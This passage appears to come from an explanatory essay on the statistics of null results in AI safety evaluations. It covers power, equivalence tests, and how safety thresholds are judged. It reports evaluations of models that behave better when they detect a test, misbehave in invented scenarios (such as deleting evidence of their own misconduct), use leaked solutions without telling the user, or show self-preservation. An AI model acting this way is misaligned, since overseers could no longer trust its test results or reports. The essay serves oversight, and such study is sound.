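For the null test, every version answered every question twice. Across 40 versions, the two sets of answers about self-interest typically differed by about three points, and the differences averaged 0.6 points. The 95% intervals excluded zero in two of the 40 cases, the number expected by chance. For the positive control, Kaplan used a Qwen model trained entirely on harmful advice. Its rate of aligned answers about self-interest fell by 12 points (95% interval 8 to 17).

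The minimum detectable effect for self-interest was about 3 points when Qwen reasoned before answering, and between 6.5 and 11 points for Llama or for Qwen without reasoning. For the 35 harmful requests it was 11 to 23 points, so a null result there rules out only large effects. The classifier contributed only 2% to 16% of the noise in the self-interest comparisons, so adding questions would reduce the noise far more than improving the classifier.

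The table shows the change in the rate of aligned answers about self-interest, in percentage points, compared with the version trained on correct advice:

| Share of harmful advice | Qwen, reasoning on | Qwen, reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 |

With reasoning on, Kaplan could bound the change at 75% harmful advice to within ±3 points, and a second training run with another seed gave a similar bound of ±4.3 points. These bounds are much more informative than a report of no significant change, but they apply only to the model with reasoning on.

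The bounds have two weaknesses. Kaplan had treated ±5 points as "no effect" when planning the experiments but did not fix that margin before taking the measurements. Results for the unmodified model also varied by up to about three points between servers, and the comparisons with reasoning enabled used different servers. The ±3 bound does not include this variation, and a null test run on a single server cannot detect it.

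Kaplan also measured how far training moved the models' internal activity along directions associated with traits such as power-seeking. Resampling the test prompts changed these measurements by only 1% to 3%, but using a second training seed changed some of them by about 20% of the full effect, so an error bar based only on the prompts would have been far too small.

### Effects that more data would not reveal

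A floor or ceiling can hide a real effect. If a model never misbehaves in the test scenarios, a new safeguard cannot lower the rate, even if it might help in harder cases. Kaplan also had answers graded from 1 to 7, and with reasoning on, 97% of the correct-advice version's answers scored 7, so the scale could show a decline but almost no improvement. The ceiling explains only part of why the reasoning model seemed unchanged, since a drop of 30 points would still have been visible.

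An average can hide changes in particular behaviours. In Kaplan's preliminary test of seven dispositions, training on harmful advice lowered the overall score by only 2.6 points (interval −8.2 to +2.4), but it lowered the self-interest score by about 18. Kaplan wrote new questions for the main study because, when a disposition is picked for its large change, the original estimate of that change tends to be too high. With the new questions, the estimated drop was 12 points.

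The choice of benchmark can even reverse the result. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) describes a Llama model fine-tuned on school mathematics that gave harmful answers less often than the original model on one benchmark and more often on another. An evaluator who averaged the two could easily have found no change.

Missing answers can also hide an effect. When Kaplan put 100 examples of harmful medical advice into Qwen's prompt, its self-interest score stayed within one point of its score with correct examples. But the model failed to finish 55 of 790 answers, compared with none when the examples were correct. The harmful examples did affect the model, but the main score didn't show this because it covered only finished answers. In another experiment, Kaplan cut off long reasoning and made the model answer instead of discarding the attempt.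 He could then detect a drop of about four points when 75% of the advice was harmful.

Redundant parts can also mask each other. Suppose a system has two filters that catch the same harmful answers:

| | Filter B on | Filter B off |
|---|---|---|
| **Filter A on** | 2% harmful | 2% harmful |
| **Filter A off** | 2% harmful | 40% harmful |

Removing either filter alone has no effect, however many times the test is run. A developer who concluded that neither filter mattered and removed both would raise the rate to 40%. To discover this, the evaluator has to test all four combinations, which statisticians call a factorial design. A system with many parts has too many combinations to test, so evaluators have to choose the parts most likely to do the same job and test those together.

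Kaplan's comparison with reasoning on and off has this structure, since reasoning compensated for most of the change in the weights. In a further experiment with 75% harmful advice, the drop was 23 points with no reasoning and 5 points with 256 tokens of reasoning. When meaningless filler replaced the reasoning, the drop was about 15 points. This suggests that the content of the reasoning accounts for most of the reduction, though it's less certain that the filler had any effect.

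### Comparing a significant result with a non-significant one

Suppose one safeguard lowers the misbehaviour rate by five points and another lowers it by three, each with a standard error of two points. The first effect is statistically significant and the second is not, but this doesn't show that only the first safeguard works, or that it works better. The two effects differ by two points, and if the tests are independent, the standard error of that difference is 2.8 points, which is larger than the difference itself.

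A reader could make the same mistake with Kaplan's results. Fine-tuning on correct medical advice lowered Llama's refusals of harmful requests by 19 points, while the 9-point drop for Qwen with reasoning on was within the noise. The 10-point difference between the models is only about 1.2 standard errors, judging by the minimum detectable effects Kaplan reports for similar comparisons, so it is weak evidence that reasoning protected Qwen.

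The evaluator should instead test the difference between the two effects. That takes more data, because the noise from all four measurements adds up. If the difference is as large as the effect in a simple ablation, detecting it with the same power takes about four times as many runs in total, because there are four versions instead of two and each needs about twice as many runs.

The opposite error is to assume that a larger sample would have made a difference significant. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports how often models used a leaked solution to a coding task without telling the user. Mythos 5.1 did so 70.1% of the time, more often than three other Claude models, but the card describes the differences as not significant "due to the small sample size". The sample may be too small to detect a real difference, but there may also be no real difference.

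### Suppressing a model's awareness of being tested

Models can often recognise when they are being tested. If a model behaves well only for that reason, its test results overstate how safe it is in real use. Some developers therefore suppress the model's internal representation of being tested and measure whether it misbehaves more. A null result would be reassuring, so readers need to know how large an effect the experiment could have missed.

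The usual method is activation steering. At each layer, a language model represents its text as long lists of numbers called activations, and some directions in the space of possible activations correspond roughly to concepts. Steering changes an activation h to

h + λv

where v is the direction for the concept and λ sets the strength. A negative λ suppresses the concept. If λ is too small, nothing happens, and if it is too large, the model produces nonsense.

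Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, a report on the model's testing before its release in 2025, describes such an experiment. Anthropic gave the model 100 invented scenarios in which it could act unethically, for example by deleting evidence of its own misconduct. Without steering, the model said in more than 80% of cases that it might be in a test, and it never misbehaved. Anthropic then suppressed 14 directions that seemed related to tests or fiction. Suppressing the most effective one raised the misbehaviour rate to 8–9%, while suppressing most of the others gave rates of 0% or 1–5%.

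The card's text gives no intervals for these rates. For 8 cases out of 100, the 95% Wilson interval is 4% to 15%. A direction with no cases could still have a true rate of up to 3%. Because the unsteered model never misbehaved, a direction had to cause misbehaviour in at least six scenarios to be significant in an exact McNemar test. No direction in the 1–5% range is therefore significant on its own. Even the strongest direction narrowly misses significance after a Bonferroni correction for 14 directions.

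The results are more convincing together. As a control, Anthropic suppressed ten random directions, and the model did not misbehave in any scenario. This is evidence that the increase was not just a side effect of disturbing the model. But the random directions matched the strength of only ten of the 14, and Anthropic had tuned the steering to produce visible effects, so the largest increase is probably exaggerated.

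Anthropic also notes that the steered model still misbehaved less often than the older Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved about 11% of the time. With 100 scenarios, a gap of two or three points could easily be due to chance.

Suppressing the model's awareness of being tested raised misbehaviour from zero to one or a few cases on 50 prompts that tested whether it would sabotage research. If the true rate had risen to 2%, a test of this size would have shown no cases 36% of the time. In a test about financial crimes, the rate stayed at zero. Anthropic takes such results as signs that the model is genuinely fairly aligned. But the model had mentioned being tested in only 10% of the financial scenarios, so there may have been little awareness to suppress.

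Evaluators also need controls other than random directions. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), steering an open model towards sycophancy, the tendency to please the user, increased its awareness of being tested about as much as steering it towards scheming. So a direction can affect the intended behaviour for a different reason than the researcher assumes.

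*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that suppressing awareness of testing did not increase self-preservation in either of the two models it steered. It could not steer Claude Haiku 4.5, which mentioned being tested more often than any other model in the study (42.6%) and showed little self-preservation. The null result therefore does not cover the model in which awareness was most likely to matter.

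Kaplan reports that Hua and colleagues (2025) trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then used steering to make it behave during tests as it did with real users. This is a positive control for these experiments because it shows that steering can reveal such a difference, at least when researchers have created it deliberately.

Results from later Claude models vary by type of behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on Claude Mythos Preview, reports that suppression made the model more willing to help with misuse but had limited effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation. Without sample sizes and intervals, a reader cannot tell whether "limited" means Anthropic ruled out a large effect or only failed to find one.

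The Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 card reports much larger behavioural tests, with about 4,100 investigations per model and 95% intervals. Many investigations share a scenario, so they are not all independent. The card's section on the model's internal activity describes what the model seemed to represent during tests, but reports no experiment that suppressed those representations.

cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, makes a similar criticism of the card for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts from its behavioural audit, an automated judge linked internal signs of test awareness to a concrete choice by the model, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. But cheema found little or no estimate of how much that awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), one outside evaluator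 declined to give an alignment assessment of a frontier model because it so often said that it was being tested.

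## What a null result should count for in a safety decision

AI developers often rely on null results when they decide to release a model. Their safety frameworks define thresholds, levels of dangerous capability that call for stronger safeguards, and developers test whether each new model has reached them. If the evidence falls short, the developer declares that the model has not reached the threshold. But the evidence can fall short either because the model lacks the capability or because the tests were too weak to detect it.

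### Thresholds declared not reached

A model reaches the CB-2 threshold in Anthropic's framework if it could replace one of the few world-leading specialists that a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new chemical or biological weapon. In June 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment" than for earlier models. Anthropic later reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1. The table shows some of the tests behind the two decisions.

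| Model | Test | Size | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Biologists plan a defence against a crop disease | 3 specialist teams, 3 generalist teams | Two generalist teams beat every specialist team |
| Mythos 5 | Teams plan a biological attack | 5 teams of three | Every plan had critical gaps |
| Mythos 5 | Chemists design a new agent | 7 with the model, 3 with only the internet | The group with the model did better |
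| Mythos 5 | RNA sequence design | 8 attempts, compared with 57 people | Average above the 75th percentile of the people |
| Mythos 5.1 | The same crop exercise | 2 specialist teams, 3 generalist teams | Graders could not reliably tell them apart |
| Mythos 5.1 | Chemistry experts rate the model's help from 0 to 4 | 3 experts | Two found it comparable to a knowledgeable expert, one gave it 0 |

In the Mythos 5.1 crop exercise, a null result is the worrying outcome. Every team could use the model, so if generalists do as well as specialists, the model may have replaced the specialists' knowledge. But a small test can easily produce this result by chance. The two specialist teams could take only ten possible pairs of places among the five teams, so even if they had come first and second, a rank-based test would have given a p-value of 10%. The exercise therefore could not have shown a statistically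 significant specialist advantage, however large it was.

The expert ratings have the opposite weakness. Anthropic notes that no expert has yet given a model a 4, the level of a world-leading expert. But with three chemistry ratings and no 4s, the bound for zero failures means that up to 63% of such experts might still give one.

Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 rarely produced new ideas and sometimes carried out plans after noticing flaws in them. It also argued that models usually do less well in real work than on well-defined tasks. It did not base its conclusion on any single test. Anthropic describes the RNA test as an early indicator of a skill that is necessary but not sufficient for designing new biological agents. A low score would have been evidence of safety, but Mythos 5 scored highly, so the conclusion depends mostly on human judgement.

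Another of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI that greatly accelerates research, including AI research. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 had not reached it, partly because AI had not produced a sustained doubling of the company's rate of progress. This evidence comes from one company with no control group, so a recent acceleration would be hard to detect.

### Do the reports support their claims?

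Stein-Perlman (2025) argued in the AI Lab Watch article *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* that developers usually fail to explain why their results indicate safety. OpenAI's o3 model matched or beat human experts on three of four biology tests, but OpenAI judged it below its high-risk threshold without saying what result would have changed that judgement. Google DeepMind published results from six multiple-choice tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro without human scores for comparison. If a developer doesn't say what result would count as dangerous, nobody can calculate how often its tests would detect a dangerous model.

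Stein-Perlman also argued that developers often underestimate their models by testing them badly. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on a test of AI research, then recalculated it to allow several attempts and got about 0.72. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* describes a more extreme case, in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a set of software vulnerabilities in the original test. With better supporting software, the same model exploited 71% on its first attempt and 100% when it had several. A larger sample in the original test would have made the estimate more precise without correcting the underestimate.

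Trials with human participants have often been too small or poorly documented. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) lists nine published comparisons of how well people perform harmful or related tasks with and without AI. Four give no sample size. Two of Anthropic's trials, one with eight people per group and one with ten, found no significant effect. By the sample-size formula, a trial with eight people per group has 80% power only for effects of about 1.4 standard deviations or more.

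In another Anthropic trial, participants drafting plans to acquire bioweapons scored 2.5 times as high with Claude Opus 4 as without AI, a statistically significant difference. Those using Claude Sonnet 4 scored 1.7 times as high, which was not statistically significant. Anthropic applied stronger safeguards to Opus 4 but judged that Sonnet 4 did not need them. The non-significant result is weak support for the judgment about Sonnet 4, because the best estimate was still a 70% improvement.

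These criticisms mostly concern models from 2025, and Anthropic's 2026 reports answer some of them. The reports set numerical benchmarks for the automated tests, and the Mythos 5 report lists the main evidence for and against CB-2. An outside assessment, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, agreed that the model probably falls short of the threshold, but noted that the decision may depend on fewer than ten experts and that Anthropic had disclosed no independent check of its conclusions about chemical and biological risk. It estimated that people had two to ten times as many resources as the model in the RNA test, so the model's score may be too low.

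Outsiders often cannot repeat developers' tests. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research centre Simula, found that several of the strongest benchmark results depended on internal software, large computing budgets or settings unavailable to the public. It found similar problems in reports from OpenAI and Google.

Developers defend their decisions partly by citing several kinds of evidence that agree. They also leave a safety margin below the dangerous level, or add safeguards in case the conclusion is wrong. Google DeepMind's framework, for example, uses Critical Capability Levels. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* describes these as levels at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm without further protection. ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* reports that the model reached an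 alert threshold for hacking ability but not the critical level. Such an alert gives the developer some protection against a test that slightly underestimates the model.

### How much risk remains after a null result

Bayes' rule gives the probability that a model is dangerous after a test finds nothing:

risk after a null = prior × (1 − power) / [prior × (1 − power) + (1 − prior) × (1 − false positive rate)]

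Suppose an evaluator initially thinks a model has a 10% chance of being dangerous, and the test has a 5% false positive rate. If its power is 30%, a dangerous model would produce a null result 70% of the time and a safe one 95% of the time:

0.10 × 0.70 / (0.10 × 0.70 + 0.90 × 0.95) = 7.6%

The null result lowers the estimated risk only from 10% to 7.6%. With 90% power, the same result would lower it to 1.2%.

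| Power | Prior risk 1% | Prior risk 10% | Prior risk 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.7% | 7.6% | 42% |
| 80% | 0.2% | 2.3% | 17% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 1.2% | 10% |
| 95% | 0.05% | 0.6% | 5% |

A power of 30% is realistic, since the large biology trial had only about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success. The starting probability also matters. If earlier models came close to a threshold and the new one is more capable, that probability should be high, and even a null result from a strong test may leave too much risk.

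The same calculation applies when several tests all return null results. Each null result from a test with 30% power multiplies the odds of danger by 0.70/0.95, or 0.74, while one from a test with 90% power multiplies them by 0.105. Null results from seven or eight independent tests with 30% power therefore lower the odds about as much as a single null result from a test with 90% power.

Tests of the same model are rarely independent. If the developer has not found the right prompts or tools, all of its tests may miss the same capability. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the developer's methods would fail to bring out a dangerous capability that the model has. The power then cannot exceed about 80%, however many questions or participants the test includes. If the prior probability that the model has the capability is 10%, a null result still leaves a probability of at least about 2%.

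### Equivalence and non-inferiority tests

Dividing results into significant and non-significant discards information. An estimated effect near zero and one just short of significance both count as null results, although the second is more worrying. The confidence interval shows the difference, and an evaluator can use it in a formal test of safety.

A non-inferiority test begins by assuming that harm has increased by at least some margin. The evaluator rejects that assumption only if the data are good enough to rule it out. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi's test for absent capabilities uses the same reversal, with a fixed success rate in place of an increase. At the 5% level, a new model passes if

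estimated increase + 1.645 × standard error < margin

Suppose a developer decides that a rise of 3 percentage points in the rate of harmful answers is the smallest that matters. Two tests of different sizes both estimate a rise of 0.5 points:

| | Larger test | Smaller test |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error (points) | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| Significant increase? | No | No |
| Upper bound (points) | 2.1 | 4.6 |
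| Passes with a 3-point margin? | Yes | No |

An ordinary significance test gives the same result for both evaluations, but only the larger one passes the non-inferiority test, because the smaller one cannot rule out a rise of 4 points. A developer who has to show non-inferiority therefore has a reason to collect more data, whereas one who only has to avoid a significant increase benefits from a small evaluation.

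A model can also pass when the increase in harm is statistically significant. If the estimate is 1.0 point and the standard error is 0.4, harm has probably risen, but the upper bound is 1.7 points, well below the margin.

An equivalence test checks both directions. The usual method, two one-sided tests (TOST), requires the effect to be significantly below the upper margin and significantly above the lower one, which is the same as requiring the 90% confidence interval to lie entirely between the margins. In the larger test, the interval runs from −1.1 to 2.1 points, so the two models are equivalent to within 3 points. An equivalence test suits an ablation in which a change either way would matter. For a safety decision, an increase usually matters more, though an unexpected fall in a capability score may mean the test went wrong.

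If the two models are equally safe, a non-inferiority test with 80% power needs

n = 6.18 × V / margin²

where V is again the variance of the difference between the two models on one prompt. The 6.18 is the square of 1.645 + 0.84. If both models give harmful answers 5% of the time and face separate prompts, V is 0.095 and a 3-point margin takes about 650 prompts per model. A margin of 1.5 points takes about 2,610. If the new model is really one point worse, the test has to detect the remaining two points of the 3-point margin, which takes more than twice as many prompts.

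Vaccaro and colleagues recommend that whenever a trial of AI assistance finds no significant effect, researchers run an equivalence test with policy-relevant margins fixed in advance. Most published safety claims do not yet meet this standard.

### Who sets the margin

People have to judge how much extra harm is acceptable, because no formula can determine it. A 3-percentage-point margin, for example, permits up to 30,000 additional harmful answers per million harmful requests. Whether that is tolerable depends on what the answers would enable.

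At present, developers mostly decide how much a null result should count. Under the EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which covers the most capable general-purpose models, companies that sign up must define measurable levels of risk and justify them. They must also add a safety margin that allows for poor elicitation, improvements after testing, and safeguards that users might get around. The Code doesn't specify how large the margin should be. Vaccaro and colleagues propose that regulators set explicit thresholds that trigger closer oversight.

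For their example, Vaccaro and colleagues suggest planning trials to detect a fivefold increase in performance. The choice of margin can decide the result. In the large biology trial, the upper limit of the 95% interval for the risk ratio was 2.62, so the trial would pass with a margin of 5 and fail with a margin of 2. A ratio is also unstable when people rarely succeed without AI. If one of ten people succeeds with AI and none of ten succeeds without it, the ratio is infinite, but chance could easily explain the difference. Yet Vaccaro and colleagues treat an infinite ratio as a sign that the model needs the highest level of scrutiny.

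The Code of Practice contains a rule that resembles a non-inferiority test. A developer can avoid some requirements, including outside evaluation, if a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than an approved reference model. Among other conditions, the new model's scores on suitable benchmarks must be no higher than the reference model's "within a negligible margin of error".

Suppose both models score about 60% on a benchmark of 200 questions. Wang's rule of thumb gives a standard error of about 3.5 points for the gap. If "margin of error" means that the increase is not statistically significant, the new model could score almost seven points higher and still qualify, and a shorter benchmark would allow a larger gap. If it means that the upper bound on the increase must lie within a small margin, the developer would need a much longer benchmark. The Code also requires a safety margin wide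 enough to cover measurement error, which supports the stricter reading.

Risk can build up over repeated comparisons. If each of five successive models may be 3 points worse than the last, the fifth could be 15 points worse than the original. The Code limits this by requiring that the reference model either was on the market before the Code was published or has completed a full risk assessment. Anthropic's comparison of Mythos 5.1 with Mythos 5 has a similar weakness, because Mythos 5 was close to the CB-2 threshold.

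### The cost of each mistake

The usual 5% significance level and 80% power allow a miss rate four times the false-alarm rate. Vaccaro and colleagues argue that this is the wrong way round when a miss could contribute to a catastrophe. They recommend at least 95% power at the 5% level, which for an ordinary two-sided test takes about 66% more participants than 80% power. At 95% power the two error rates are only equal, so if a miss does far more harm than a false alarm, the same argument could justify a looser significance level.

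A looser level increases power without any new data. Take a one-sided test with 30% power at the 5% level. Raising the level to 20% increases its power to about 61%. If a false alarm costs 1 unit and a miss costs L units, the expected cost with a 10% prior risk is

0.1 × L × chance of a miss + 0.9 × chance of a false alarm

If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm (L = 100), the looser significance level reduces the expected loss from 7.0 to 4.1. If the two are equally bad (L = 1), it nearly doubles the expected loss, from 0.12 to 0.22. The looser level is worthwhile only if a miss is more than about four times as bad as a false alarm.

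Vaccaro and colleagues apply the same reasoning to multiple comparisons. A strict correction such as Bonferroni can cause an evaluation to miss a real danger, so they recommend milder corrections, although these produce more false alarms. They also recommend reporting the p-values before and after correction, with effect sizes and intervals.

False alarms can delay useful products and restrict legitimate research. When Anthropic released Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, it added classifiers that redirect advanced biology questions to a less capable model. It acknowledged favoring broad coverage over precision to launch sooner. Researchers with harmless projects may therefore lose access to the stronger model, although Anthropic planned to give vetted users access to its biology capabilities.

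Safeguards of this kind are less drastic than cancelling a release, so developers can reasonably adopt them on weaker evidence. Anthropic did so for Mythos 5 even though it had declared that the model did not reach the CB-2 threshold. For a lower threshold, CB-1, which concerns help with known weapons, Anthropic goes further and treats the model as dangerous unless there is compelling evidence otherwise. A null result from a weak test therefore does not change the decision to apply safeguards. This approach still depends on the safeguards working, and Anthropic thinks a determined and well-resourced state could have a significant chance of getting the unprotected model, for example by stealing it.

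### Preregistration and the limits of outside testing

A margin protects the public only if the developer chooses it before seeing the results. Otherwise a developer whose upper bound is 4.6 points can decide that 5 points is acceptable. Preregistration means recording the main outcome, margin, sample size and analysis in advance. Publishing these plans could reveal dangerous methods, so Vaccaro and colleagues propose that national AI safety institutes keep them in secure repositories and arrange independent reviews before data collection begins.

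A developer can improve a test without moving the threshold, as Anthropic did with its RNA test. The company found that two new measures distinguished recent models better than the old ones. It reported both sets but still applied its benchmarks for notable capability to the original measures.

Outside evaluators often lack the time to run tests with high power. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported in July 2026 that some had only days to study a model before release, down from weeks. Several testers may also share one rate-limited connection. Testing only a quarter as many tasks doubles the minimum detectable effect. More realistic tests are also expensive. One company wanted to test models on unpublished software vulnerabilities, which can cost $50,000 to $100,000 each.

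Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that evaluators have to stay on good terms with developers because access is voluntary. A null result from an outside evaluator is therefore more informative if the report describes how much access and time the evaluator had. *Audit Cards* (2025) found that most evaluation reports omitted the level and type of access.

### What official guidance and law ask for

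The EU Code of Practice comes closest to a legal standard for statistical power. Companies that follow it commit to evaluations with "internal validity", which they can show with, for example, large enough samples and measurements of statistical significance and power. The Code does not set a fixed sample size or level of power. It gives 20 business days as an appropriate testing period for most risks and methods, and calls for enough compute to repeat tests.

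In a report to the EU's AI Office, developers must justify each decision to proceed, including the safety margins they used and the foreseeable conditions that would invalidate the justification. This addresses Stein-Perlman's complaint that companies do not explain what would change their minds. Developers must also provide at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Five samples can help reviewers spot a broken test but are far too few to estimate a failure rate.

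Companies don't have to follow the Code. They can show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for these models since August 2, 2026.

US federal guidance is also voluntary. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a draft guide in January 2026 on choosing and running benchmarks and reporting the results. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends using power analysis to check whether a benchmark has enough questions, and weighing power against cost when choosing the number of questions and repeats. But its guidance does not cover trials of AI assistance, tests of how models tend to behave, or the interpretation of results.
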